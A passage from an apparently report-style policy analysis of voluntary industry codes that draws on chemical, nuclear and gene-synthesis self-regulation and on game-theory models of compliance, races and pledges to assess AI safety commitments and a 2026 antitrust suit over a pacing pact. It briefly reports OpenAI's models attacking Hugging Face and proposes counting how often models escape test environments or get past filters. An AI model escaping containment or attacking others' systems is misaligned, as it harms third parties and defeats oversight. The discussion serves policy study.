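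King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, and they owned about a third of the plants. For each plant, King and Lenox added up the emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated E*, the emissions one would expect from a plant of that size in that line of business, and scored the plant on the difference between this and its actual emissions E:

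RE = E − E*.

A plant with a positive score is dirtier than its peers.

Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to join. After the programme began, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. That method can only detect an effect from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox are therefore fairly confident that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress, but less sure that it slowed them down.

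There are other reasons for caution. Members may have looked dirtier than non-members because they reported their emissions more honestly. Emissions from the whole industry, weighted by toxicity, also fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members began cutting theirs faster after 1990 while members continued at their old pace. One explanation is that the code drew activists' attention to the firms that hadn't joined. If so, the code helped reduce non-members' emissions, but a comparison of members with non-members would treat that reduction as evidence against the code. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox himself instead credited the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

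Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a larger sample of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried harder to correct for self-selection. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the correction with an example. If local politics in New Jersey force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, the code becomes cheaper for Dow to join, and all of Dow's plants become members. But those politics shouldn't directly affect emissions from a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's emissions change when outside pressure like this pushes Dow to join, the code is probably the cause.

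By this method, members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution from all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase from membership equalled three to four years of reductions.

The main weakness is the assumption that knowledge doesn't spread between a company's plants. If Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and installed it in Louisiana, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting drop in pollution to the code. The size of the effect also depends on the data, although none of the results suggests that the code reduced pollution. The earlier draft, with about 500 fewer plants, found no average effect on pollution per employee in most versions of the analysis and an increase of 7–9% in a few.

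King and Lenox suggest that a promise to pollute less could lead a company to pollute more because a shared code can hide differences between companies. Before the code exists, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders can tell which ones are serious. Once they all display the same logo, a careless company gets some of the credit that the careful ones earned and can ease off. The AI codes carry this risk too, because a company that published a detailed safety framework and one that published nothing can both call themselves Seoul signatories.

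Responsible Care looks much better on accidents, though the evidence is mixed. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that earlier research covering 1988 to 2001 found significantly fewer accidents among members than among comparable non-members. Estimates of the reduction ranged from about 0.7 to about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the statistical method. The paper's own analysis of 1995 to 2010 found no significant reduction. Perhaps the benefit was limited to the early years, or other companies had caught up.

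So the same code, over the same years, seems to have been associated with more pollution and fewer accidents. This is likely because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, which gives it a reason to follow good safety advice, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If this is right, voluntary AI codes should work best on dangers that hurt the developer, such as a model that damages the company's own systems or misleads its paying customers. They should work less well at stopping a stranger from using the model to make a pathogen, particularly if nobody can trace the help back to the model.

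### Outside certification from 2005

Outsiders had doubted the companies' self-assessments for years. In 1992, a campaign group called 192 member plants and asked nine questions about their safety and environmental policies, which the code required them to make public. According to Li and colleagues, 58% responded, and only 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced voluntary peer review in 1996. When the campaigners repeated the exercise two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

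The association then made certification by outside auditors compulsory. It approved the change in 2002, launched the system in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to pass. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes how it worked. Accredited firms audited each company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company had to renew its certificate every three years. The auditors checked that the company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress toward them, but didn't require any particular level of emissions.

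Two groups of economists tested the effect by comparing the change among members with the change among non-members over the same years:

effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before).

If members' emissions fell by 12% and everyone else's by 10%, for instance, certification would get credit for two percentage points at most.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that third-party certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

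These results give little support to the hope that audits will fix voluntary codes, but they don't prove that certification was useless. Random variation in the data could hide a small benefit. Companies also had three years' warning, so some may have improved before 2005, in which case the comparison would miss part of the gain. And auditors can't add much by checking for things the law already requires. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that government rules covered 13% of the code's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

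The most important explanation is probably that auditors checked companies' systems for meeting their goals, and a company can have an excellent system for pursuing unambitious goals. Auditors under the 2026 White House Accord will similarly assess whether a company's controls operate as the company intended. The evidence from the chemical industry suggests that this kind of audit is unlikely to change much by itself.

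### ISO 14001

The certification in Responsible Care was modelled on ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. A facility that wants the certificate has to review its environmental practices, write a plan, assign responsibilities and have a way to correct problems, but it doesn't have to meet any emissions limit. Setting up the system and passing the first audit cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility in the early years. Any company willing to pay can join, even one with a poor legal record.

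Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined 3,709 US facilities subject to air-pollution law, 151 of which had the certificate by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 that regulators listed a facility as breaking the rules. The average was 11.4%, or about 2.7 months out of 24. After adjusting for each facility's earlier record and for the decision to join, they found that certification reduced this share by 7.7 percentage points, or about 1.8 months.

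That effect is large but very uncertain. With only 151 certified facilities, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a week to nearly three and a half months. The method also assumes that a facility's emissions in 1995 and 1996 affected its later compliance only by making it more or less likely to join, which is open to doubt. The measure of compliance may also be biased, because regulators decided which facilities were breaking the rules, and the regulators whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed thought well of ISO 14001. One called it the "gold standard", though he added that very few officials would give a certified facility an automatic pass. If officials were even slightly more lenient toward certified facilities, some of the measured improvement reflects that leniency rather than better compliance.

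In *Covenants with weak swords*, a companion article on emissions, Potoski and Prakash (2005) analysed more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. Vidovic and colleagues mention two studies with different results. One from 2005 found a weak negative effect on improvement in emissions, and one from 2009 found that early adopters did better than later ones.

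Outside certification may have helped here but not in Responsible Care because facilities chose to get an ISO certificate, while the chemical association imposed certification on every member. A manager who wants an audit will probably make better use of it, and no statistical correction for that is perfect. The outcomes studied also differ. Potoski and Prakash note that some companies break environmental rules out of ignorance. A management system is a good remedy for a missed filing or a forgotten inspection, but a weaker one for a factory that pollutes because cleaner equipment is expensive.

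Most commitments in the AI codes include procedural tasks, such as publishing a report before launch or running a test on schedule. A well-audited management system might have made Google publish its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card on time, but it might not make a company give up a profitable release.

### Regulators who keep watching

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to learn when companies keep this kind of promise. Some facilities had told the Environmental Protection Agency that they were policing themselves, under a policy that reduced penalties for companies that reported their own violations.

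Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made the promises under an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records, whose promises matter most, were also significantly less likely to keep them. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be a useful tool but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

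The main weakness is that regulators don't choose at random which facilities to watch, and may concentrate on large, prominent ones that would have kept their promises anyway. Still, the finding about threats suggests that a government may achieve less by summoning companies, hinting at legislation and collecting signatures than by asking for little and inspecting regularly. Most of the AI summits took the first approach.

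### Nuclear power

The strongest case for a private code comes from American nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and all of them joined. The institute inspects each plant roughly every two years, for a week or more at a time. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know where problems are likely to be. They read the paperwork and watch people work in the control room and in maintenance. The institute then grades the plant, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's.

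A bad grade can cost a plant money, because the industry's mutual insurer takes the institute's assessments into account. The institute also has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* is the standard account, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, the institute had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the commission, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

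The companies also share the cost of an accident. Under a federal law, if damage from one reactor exceeds its operator's insurance, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor, so a company that runs six reactors could owe around $900 million for an accident at another company's reactor. This gives it a good reason to want the weakest operator inspected and to accept inspections itself.

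Safety improved a great deal. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, in which a reactor's protection system stops it because something has gone wrong, fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. Rees gives the institute much of the credit, but nobody can say how much of the improvement it caused, because every operator belonged to it and there is no comparison group. Other changes may also have contributed. The regulator tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. They also had a financial incentive to avoid shutdowns, since a reactor that keeps running earns more.

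The institute and the regulator also missed a problem that developed over years at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure.

King and Lenox point out that the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry and little economic competition, since most operators were local monopolies whose regulated prices covered their costs. In AI, by contrast, rivals launch models within days of each other. But competition may do less harm than this contrast suggests. The economist Catherine Hausman found no evidence that the many American reactors that moved into competitive electricity markets around 2000 became less safe. However, the inspections and the regulator had been in place for two decades by then, and setting them up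 under intense competition would have been much harder.

### Gene synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order are the closest parallel to AI developers because their product is dual-use in the same way. Customers submit a sequence online and receive the DNA by post. Most are doing ordinary research, but someone could order part of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin.

In 2009, several leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol. Members check who the customer is and compare each ordered gene with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, a specialist reviews the order and may ask the customer what it is for. The company refuses the order if the answer is unsatisfactory. Members keep records of their orders so that investigators can consult them later.

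The consortium has long estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes. That is impressive coverage for a voluntary code, but market share is a poor measure of protection. Suppose that members catch 95% of dangerous orders and the other suppliers catch none. If attackers picked suppliers in proportion to their size, the system would catch

0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76,

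or 76% of them. An attacker who goes straight to a supplier that doesn't screen faces no check at all. The same is true of restrictions on AI models when a rival's model of similar ability is free to download.

Non-members also have a cost advantage. Screening software produces false alarms that a specialist with a doctorate has to review. As DNA gets cheaper, the cost of this review makes up a larger share of the price, so a supplier that skips it can undercut its competitors. This is a free-rider problem, because all suppliers benefit if nobody causes a disaster with synthetic DNA, but only some pay to prevent one. Small machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA add to the difficulty, since no supplier receives an order to screen.

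Governments have mostly supported the system with guidance. The United States issued voluntary guidelines in 2010. In 2024, it planned to require federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen, which would have used federal spending to pressure non-members. An executive order in May 2025 then required officials to revise or replace that plan.

Researchers can test compliance with this code by placing orders, which isn't possible with most promises about catastrophic risks. In the best-known test, reported in 2024, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, tried to buy fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six suppliers, including members of the consortium, shipped the DNA.

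The comparison is weak here too, because the test didn't measure how the same suppliers would have done without the protocol. The buyers were also biosecurity experts who knew how screening works, and a less knowledgeable person might well have been caught or put off. The researchers didn't assemble a virus, which takes skills that few people have. Still, a failure rate of about 95% shows that a company can follow a reasonable protocol in good faith and provide little protection against a capable opponent. Self-reports would not have revealed this, because every member could truthfully have said that it screened its orders.

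### Which features went with better results

The table compares the programmes on the features that the researchers in this field mention most.

| Programme | Outside inspection | Consequence of failing | Regulator in the background | Shared cost of one firm's accident | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | Voluntary peer review from 1996 | Expulsion, never used | Ordinary environmental law | Reputation | More pollution, fewer accidents |
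| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Compulsory, of management systems | No certificate | Stricter environmental law | Reputation | No detectable change |
| ISO 14001 | Usual, of management systems | No certificate | Ordinary environmental law | Very little | Better compliance; mixed on emissions |
| Nuclear institute | Regular, of plants and staff | Bad grade, dearer insurance, referral to regulator | Can close a plant | Reputation and money | Large improvement, cause uncertain |
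| Gene-synthesis consortium | Not routine | Loss of membership | Mostly guidance | Reputation | Most test orders filled |

Andrew King reached similar conclusions from a wider set of programmes. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he argues that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and on clear and impartial checks of compliance. He adds a feature missing from the table, a forum where members can discuss problems and change the rules. AI codes especially need such a forum because their tests and thresholds become outdated quickly.

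Five rows are too few to show which feature matters most, particularly as the nuclear institute has all of them. Responsible Care before and after 2005 is a useful comparison, because the association added outside inspection while the other features changed less. Researchers couldn't detect a benefit, so inspection alone doesn't seem to be enough. At nuclear plants, inspectors looked at how people ran the reactor, and a bad result led to higher costs or a visit from the regulator. King and Lenox similarly suggest that a code may need explicit sanctions, administered by "informed outsiders".

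The effect of shared exposure is harder to judge. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that failed self-regulation often harms the whole industry. That explains why chemical companies created a code after Bhopal, and probably why AI companies sign commitments after damaging events, but it doesn't ensure that they keep to them. King and Lenox observe that the chemical companies shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing public opinion instead of the factories. Routine pollution also did little to remind people of Bhopal. Nuclear operators share financial costs as well as a reputation, and advertising can't reduce those costs.

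AI developers share very little of each other's liability. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI alone. If all signatories paid into a common insurance pool that covered damage caused by any of them, Google and Anthropic would have a direct interest in how well OpenAI secures its test environments. They would also have a reason to keep reckless companies out of the code, the opposite of what happened in Responsible Care. The obvious obstacle is that companies would have to agree to pay for their competitors' mistakes. Congress required this of nuclear operators, who had not agreed to it among themselves.

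Sanctions also have a drawback, since a company can avoid them by leaving a voluntary code or never joining. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, identified Responsible Care's collective-action problems early on and wanted a regulatory approach that went beyond the industry's own programme. The nuclear institute avoids losing members this way because reactor operators, unlike AI developers, need a government licence, and few would want to face the regulator or the insurer as the only operator outside the institute.

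### From yearly emissions to rare catastrophes

Applying this evidence to AI requires care. Researchers could study chemical plants because American law made the plants report on hundreds of chemicals every year, whether or not their owners had joined the code. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries. They didn't use accidents to measure environmental performance because accidents were too rare to reveal much about a given firm.

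The catastrophes that the AI codes are meant to prevent are rarer still. Suppose that a developer outside the codes has a 1% chance of enabling one in any year, and that membership halves this to 0.5%, which would be an excellent result for a voluntary code. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, a researcher would need about 4,700 developer-years of data in each group, which would take 470 years with ten members and ten non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had fourteen years of data on thousands of plants, and every plant produced the outcome they studied every year.

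A long period without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence that the code works. If the code had no effect and each of its ten members had a 1% annual chance of enabling a catastrophe, there would still be a 60% chance of getting through five years without one. Companies would naturally cite those five years as proof of the code's success.

Inspectors can trace a chemical release to a valve in a particular plant, but AI's role in a disaster may stay hidden. Someone who used AI to plan a biological attack might have consulted several models, along with textbooks and a former colleague, and is unlikely to explain which of them was decisive. If the attacker downloaded a model, there may be no record of its use. Researchers could then count the attack against the wrong company or overlook AI's role.

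Industries in which disasters are rare usually measure the smaller events that come before them. Nuclear operators, for example, count automatic shutdowns because learning from meltdowns alone would require an unacceptable number of them. AI developers could count how often a model gets out of a test environment, what share of attempts get past a filter in a standard test, and how many hours pass before staff notice. Test purchases from gene synthesis companies show that outsiders can collect some data of this kind. If every AI developer above a certain size had to report such figures in the same form, as chemical plants report emissions, then in five or ten years researchers could compare developers that signed a code with those that didn't, as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry's Responsible Care program.

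Small events are useful evidence, though, only if they are related to the serious risk in question. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. According to the panel that later investigated BP's American refineries, the company had wrongly taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the risk of a major explosion was under control. Injury rates don't measure hazards such as the pressure in a distillation tower. An AI company could make the same mistake if it took a low rate of rude or biased answers from its chatbot as evidence that it was safe from biological misuse. The choice of measure also matters for Responsible Care, since researchers who had measured only accidents would have reached the opposite conclusion about it from those who had measured only pollution.

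The record of older industries may understate how well voluntary codes could work for AI. Much of the harm from chemical plants came from equipment that was expensive to replace, and the plants belonged to hundreds of firms with thin margins. A handful of rich companies train the most capable AI models, and some of the safeguards, such as monitoring an agent while it runs, cost little compared with training. Frontier AI resembles nuclear power more than chemicals in its number of firms, but it lacks nuclear power's other features, which include inspectors who know the work, costs shared among firms, and a regulator that can shut down a plant.

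## What theory predicts about joining, complying and leaving

Older industries have had too few voluntary programmes to show which features make a code work. Theorists instead use what a company would gain and lose to predict when it would join a code, keep its promises or leave. The reliability of these predictions depends on their assumptions, some of which don't suit AI developers.

### Reputation as a club good

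Economists call something a club good if members can share it and others can be kept out, as with a golf club's course. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, apply the idea to voluntary environmental programmes, whose members share a reputation. Members contribute mainly by meeting the programme's obligations, which also gives the public cleaner air free of charge. In return, only members may use the programme's name, and one member's use doesn't leave less for the others.

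A voluntary code needs both entry standards and enforcement. The standards define what membership means, and enforcement (audits, public disclosure and sanctions) gives outsiders a reason to believe that members meet them. Stricter standards make the code's name more valuable but deter some companies from joining. A larger membership makes the name better known, but if every company joins, the name no longer distinguishes any of them. The LEED programme for green buildings handles this trade-off with four tiers, from Certified to Platinum. An AI code could similarly have a basic tier for developers that publish their test results and a higher one for those that let outsiders verify them.

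The best sponsor for a code may depend on how much the public stands to gain. *Green Clubs*, a formal model by the economists van 't Veld and Kotchen, assumes perfect monitoring and a government that can't control how many firms join. Under those assumptions, the government may do better to leave a voluntary programme to industry if the public benefit is small, and to environmental groups if it is large. Preventing a pandemic is a very large public benefit, yet governments and companies have written nearly all the AI codes.

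A good reputation also benefits a company only if outsiders reward it, and Potoski and Prakash warn that each outsider may leave that to others. Organic food sells partly because buyers expect it to improve their own health. A bank benefits from an AI assistant that doesn't leak its data, but it gets no private benefit from a filter that stops a stranger making a pathogen. The filter may also block some of the bank's own work. Joining a code therefore probably earns a developer the least reward for the safeguards that matter most to the public.

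Companies may also join to delay regulation, although non-members benefit from the delay too. Lenox cites theoretical work showing that some companies will still join if they fear the code would otherwise fail. Suppose regulation would cost each company 25, compliance costs 10, and officials will hold off as long as four leading companies comply. Each of the four saves 15 by complying. A fifth company can stay out and save the full 25, because the other four are enough to delay regulation. This arrangement works only if officials can see whether the four are complying.

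### Who joins a code without checks

Adverse selection occurs when the companies that outsiders would least want in a code gain most from joining. Suppose a careful company's record gives it a reputation worth 30, and a careless company's record gives it one worth 5. Both join a code with no checks, and outsiders now judge them only by their membership, so each gets the average, 17.5. The careless company gains 12.5 and the careful one loses 12.5. If the careful company leaves, membership is worth only 5.

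Lenox adds that membership works partly as insurance, because it may help a company show in court that it took reasonable care. This protection is worth most to companies that expect trouble. Once they have it, they also have less reason to spend money on safety, a problem economists call moral hazard.

This problem affects some programmes more than others. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes in 2003, and Potoski and Prakash cite their work as evidence that some programmes attract leaders and others attract laggards.

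AI codes don't clearly fit the prediction of adverse selection so far. The first companies to join the 2023 White House commitments were mostly well-established developers, but the White House chose which companies to approach, and adverse selection depends on companies choosing for themselves. The problem may become more serious when little-known developers want a respectable label to show customers.

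Potoski and Prakash point out that a code can attract laggards and still succeed. A careless company that improves after joining does more for the public than a careful one that gets credit for what it was already doing. But the code has to make the careless company improve, which again requires enforcement.

### Comply, cheat or leave

A small model puts these incentives together. The numbers are purely illustrative. Complying costs a company c, and membership is worth b. If the company stays in the code but cheats, outsiders catch it with probability p, and it then loses b and pays a penalty s. Its expected gains are:

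- b − c if it complies
- b − p(b + s) if it cheats
- 0 if it leaves

Complying is at least as good as cheating when

p(b + s) ≥ c.

With c = 10, b = 20 and s = 5, p must be at least 10/25, or 0.4. An auditor who examined half of all model releases and caught 80% of the lapses in them would just reach that level.

Unrestrained rivals raise the cost of complying because they can launch while a careful company is still testing. If they add 6 to the cost, the chance of getting caught, p, must reach 16/25, or 0.64, and the same auditor would have to examine 80% of releases. The table compares the company's choices when p is 0.5 and when it is 0.9.

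| Cost added by rivals | Gain from complying | Gain from cheating, p = 0.5 | Gain from cheating, p = 0.9 | Best choice, p = 0.5 | Best choice, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 | −2.5 | Comply | Comply |
| 6 | 4 | 7.5 | −2.5 | Cheat | Comply |
| 12 | −2 | 7.5 | −2.5 | Cheat | Leave |

When rivals add 12 to the cost of complying, the total rises to 22. Membership is worth only 20, so an honest company does better to leave. A dishonest one does better to stay and cheat unless p is above 0.8. Competition could therefore stop every member from complying without shortening the list of signatories, so a stable list is poor evidence that a code is working.

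Heavier penalties help only up to a point. When rivals add nothing, raising the penalty s from 5 to 20 lowers the chance of detection p needed for compliance from 0.4 to 0.25. When rivals add 12, no penalty can make the company comply, because it can escape the penalty by leaving. Raising s to 20 would then only make a cheating company leave at a lower chance of detection, once p passes 0.5.

A penalty for leaving works better. Potoski and Prakash note that investors may punish a company for staying out of a programme even if they don't reward it for joining. If leaving cost the company 5, complying at a loss of 2 would be better as long as p was at least 0.88.

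### The least careful supplier

On a low island where each household maintains its own stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called this the weakest-link rule. If household i contributes xᵢ, the protection that everyone gets is

X = min xᵢ.

Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and the world needs only one that works. In the more familiar case, the contributions are added together.

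Misuse of AI is close to a weakest-link problem. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and four of them stop 90% of attackers while the fifth stops 20%. An attacker who knows this goes to the fifth. That attacker's chances don't change if the other four improve from 90% to 99%, but they halve if the fifth improves from 20% to 60%.

The total risk of accidents is closer to the sum of each developer's risk. If each of the five developers has a 2% chance a year of losing control of a model during testing, the expected number of such accidents is 0.10 a year. A developer that halves its own risk lowers that number by 0.01, whatever the other four do. A code with few members can therefore reduce accidents somewhat, but its effect on misuse depends heavily on the developers outside it.

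The contrast is less sharp in practice. Attackers don't always know which supplier is weakest, and some will try the most famous chatbot and give up. The weakest-link rule also applies only to models capable enough to be dangerous. In the months before open-weight developers catch up, only the leading companies supply a new ability, so the weakest link is one of them.

Hirshleifer's theory predicts that free riding will be rarest under the weakest-link rule, because a household that neglects its wall gets flooded, and most common under the best-shot rule, because everyone waits for someone else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, report that experiments in which people contributed one after another strongly confirmed both predictions.

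It would be risky to expect AI developers to show the same restraint as the islanders, who all want to stay dry and can all see the sea wall. A developer that publishes weights may think the danger is exaggerated or expect the harm to fall on people elsewhere. Other developers then have little reason to exceed its standard, at least for misuse.

Some AI safety work follows the best-shot rule. Once one company publishes a reliable test for a dangerous ability, every other company can use it. Theory predicts that companies will do too little of this work, so a code could usefully require members to share the cost of that work.

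### Races and pledges

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pledges in a race between two developers. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them and moves v times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, and the two share it if they tie. A developer that skips precautions has a probability r of a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

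In the main examples, v is 1.5 and the prize is 10,000 in a race of about 100 rounds, so the developers' other earnings and spending are almost irrelevant. Suppose r is 50%. Counting only the prize and averaging it over the rounds, two careful developers get 50 each. If one cuts corners, it finishes sooner and can expect 0.5 × 150 = 75, while its careful rival gets nothing. If both cut corners, each can expect 37.5. Each developer does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, but when both do so, they end up worse off than if both had been careful.

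This conflict between private and joint interest arises when

1 − 1/v < r < 1 − 1/(3v),

which is between 33% and 78% when v is 1.5. At higher risks, developers choose precautions unprompted. At lower risks they do better, jointly as well as individually, by taking their chances.

Han and colleagues model 100 developers that race in pairs. Developers that earn less tend to copy those that earn more. Before a race, a pair can pledge to take precautions, but the pledge holds only if both agree. If a developer breaks its pledge, its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. Nobody punishes a developer that never pledged.

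Pledges improved the outcome or left it unharmed across the whole range of risk:

- At low risk, developers that openly refused to pledge and took risks did best.
- In the lower part of the conflict range, the most successful developers pledged, kept their word and punished cheats. They cut corners only when the other side hadn't pledged.
- At higher risks, developers that took precautions without pledging dominated.

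Some developers who made false pledges survived when punishing them slowed the punisher just as much. An earlier paper by the same group, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), considered punishing all unsafe conduct, whether or not the developer had made a pledge. Such punishment can discourage risk-taking even when the risks benefit the developers as a group. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises later work in which some developers have far more connections and influence than others. In that work, the conflict was milder and there was less need for regulation.

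These results depend on very strong enforcement. Developers in the model always notice a broken pledge, so p is effectively 1. The standard punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which is far harsher than any penalty in an AI code.

The model also assumes that a disaster wipes out the risk-taking developer's own gains and harms nobody else. If outsiders also lost nine times the prize, the total loss would be ten times as large, and society should want precautions whenever r exceeded about 3.3%, rather than 33%, but the developers' own incentives would stay the same. Letting companies opt out of a pledge looks attractive in the model largely because those that opt out risk only their own gains.

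### Promises that depend on rivals

The successful pledgers in that model promise to be careful only with others who have made the same promise. The small model of compliance helps to explain why this works. With p at 0.5, a company's cost is 10 if its rivals comply, so it complies too, but 16 if they cheat, so it cheats. The industry is therefore stable when everyone complies and also when everyone cheats. A promise to hold back as long as rivals do can help companies reach the better outcome, because none of them risks being careful alone.

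Companies can misjudge each other. If a company watches five rivals, and each year has a 5% chance for each rival of wrongly concluding that it has dropped its safeguards, the company has about a 23% chance each year of relaxing its own by mistake. A single careless rival can also release everyone else from their promises. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than any such rival limits the damage, but OpenAI's standard still falls as the rival's does.

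Companies could avoid some of these mistakes by agreeing on the conditions together, but antitrust law makes that risky. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for leading developers to coordinate on pace. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The law firm Holland & Knight's guide, *AI Pacing Agreements*, describes one possible agreement, under which a model that showed a given dangerous capability would have to pass agreed safety checks before its developer could continue.

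The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a bare agreement between competitors to limit output without considering its benefits. They weigh benefits against harms when a restraint is part of a legitimate collaboration. According to Holland & Knight, courts would therefore treat a promise to slow down together very differently from a joint investment in safety research by companies that set their own timetables. Good intentions may not protect an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public.

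Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The subscribers argue that an agreed slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less, but they don't object to any company slowing down on its own (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their complaint relies on the companies' own public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). This matters for conditional promises, which can't influence anybody unless they are announced. In November a judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

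Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver from the government for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies could work together on safety without one, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion has some basis, because companies that jointly set a safety threshold also influence when a smaller competitor can launch. Robert Pitofsky, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, took a middle position in *Self Regulation and Antitrust*. He wanted enforcers to watch for abuses without letting rigid readings of the law block well-intended self-regulation.

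Antitrust law also limits penalties. Lenox notes that fines imposed by a trade association are likely to worry antitrust officials, and that companies may not collectively boycott an offender. Raising the chance of detection is safer. Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access much like an employee's, and Holland & Knight observe that this requires no coordination between competitors. In the small model, companies can therefore raise p on their own, but they need government help to raise s much or to reduce the harm that rivals do to each other.

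A waiver would still leave foreign developers outside the pact. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily calling the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". China Daily has its own political reasons for saying so, but the weakest-link argument gives its complaint some support.

### Testing the predictions

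Researchers could test several of these predictions. If how much a company loses by complying depends on what its rivals do, companies should weaken their safeguards soon after a competitor releases a comparable model without such safeguards. Researchers could check this by comparing the dates of framework revisions and such releases. They could test for adverse selection by scoring developers' safety practices before a new code opens, then seeing which developers join.

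The weakest-link argument implies that when one developer tightens its filters, attackers will switch to another developer's model. Incident reports that named the models attackers used would help show whether this happens, although people who run downloaded models leave few traces.

Theory predicts that stronger enforcement will make some members leave. The EU Code lost signatories around the time the Commission gained the power to fine providers, but leaving the code would not have protected them from fines.

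The most doubtful assumption concerns the value of membership. OpenAI and Google already have powerful reputations, and being a Seoul signatory probably adds little. If b is close to zero for such companies, the model predicts that they will cheat or leave as soon as compliance burdens them at all. OpenAI nevertheless accepted weeks of delay, perhaps because it feared an accident or a lawsuit. Some of its staff presumably also care about safety for its own sake. The model leaves out this motive because it treats a company as a single calculating person.

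Potoski and Prakash describe a sociological view in which professional norms and shared learning lead members to comply without much punishment. The model also leaves out members who don't know how to comply. A small AI developer that doesn't know how to run a biology test might leave a code if it is penalized, but stay if a larger member gives it a ready-made test.

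## Trials of outside checks and information sharing

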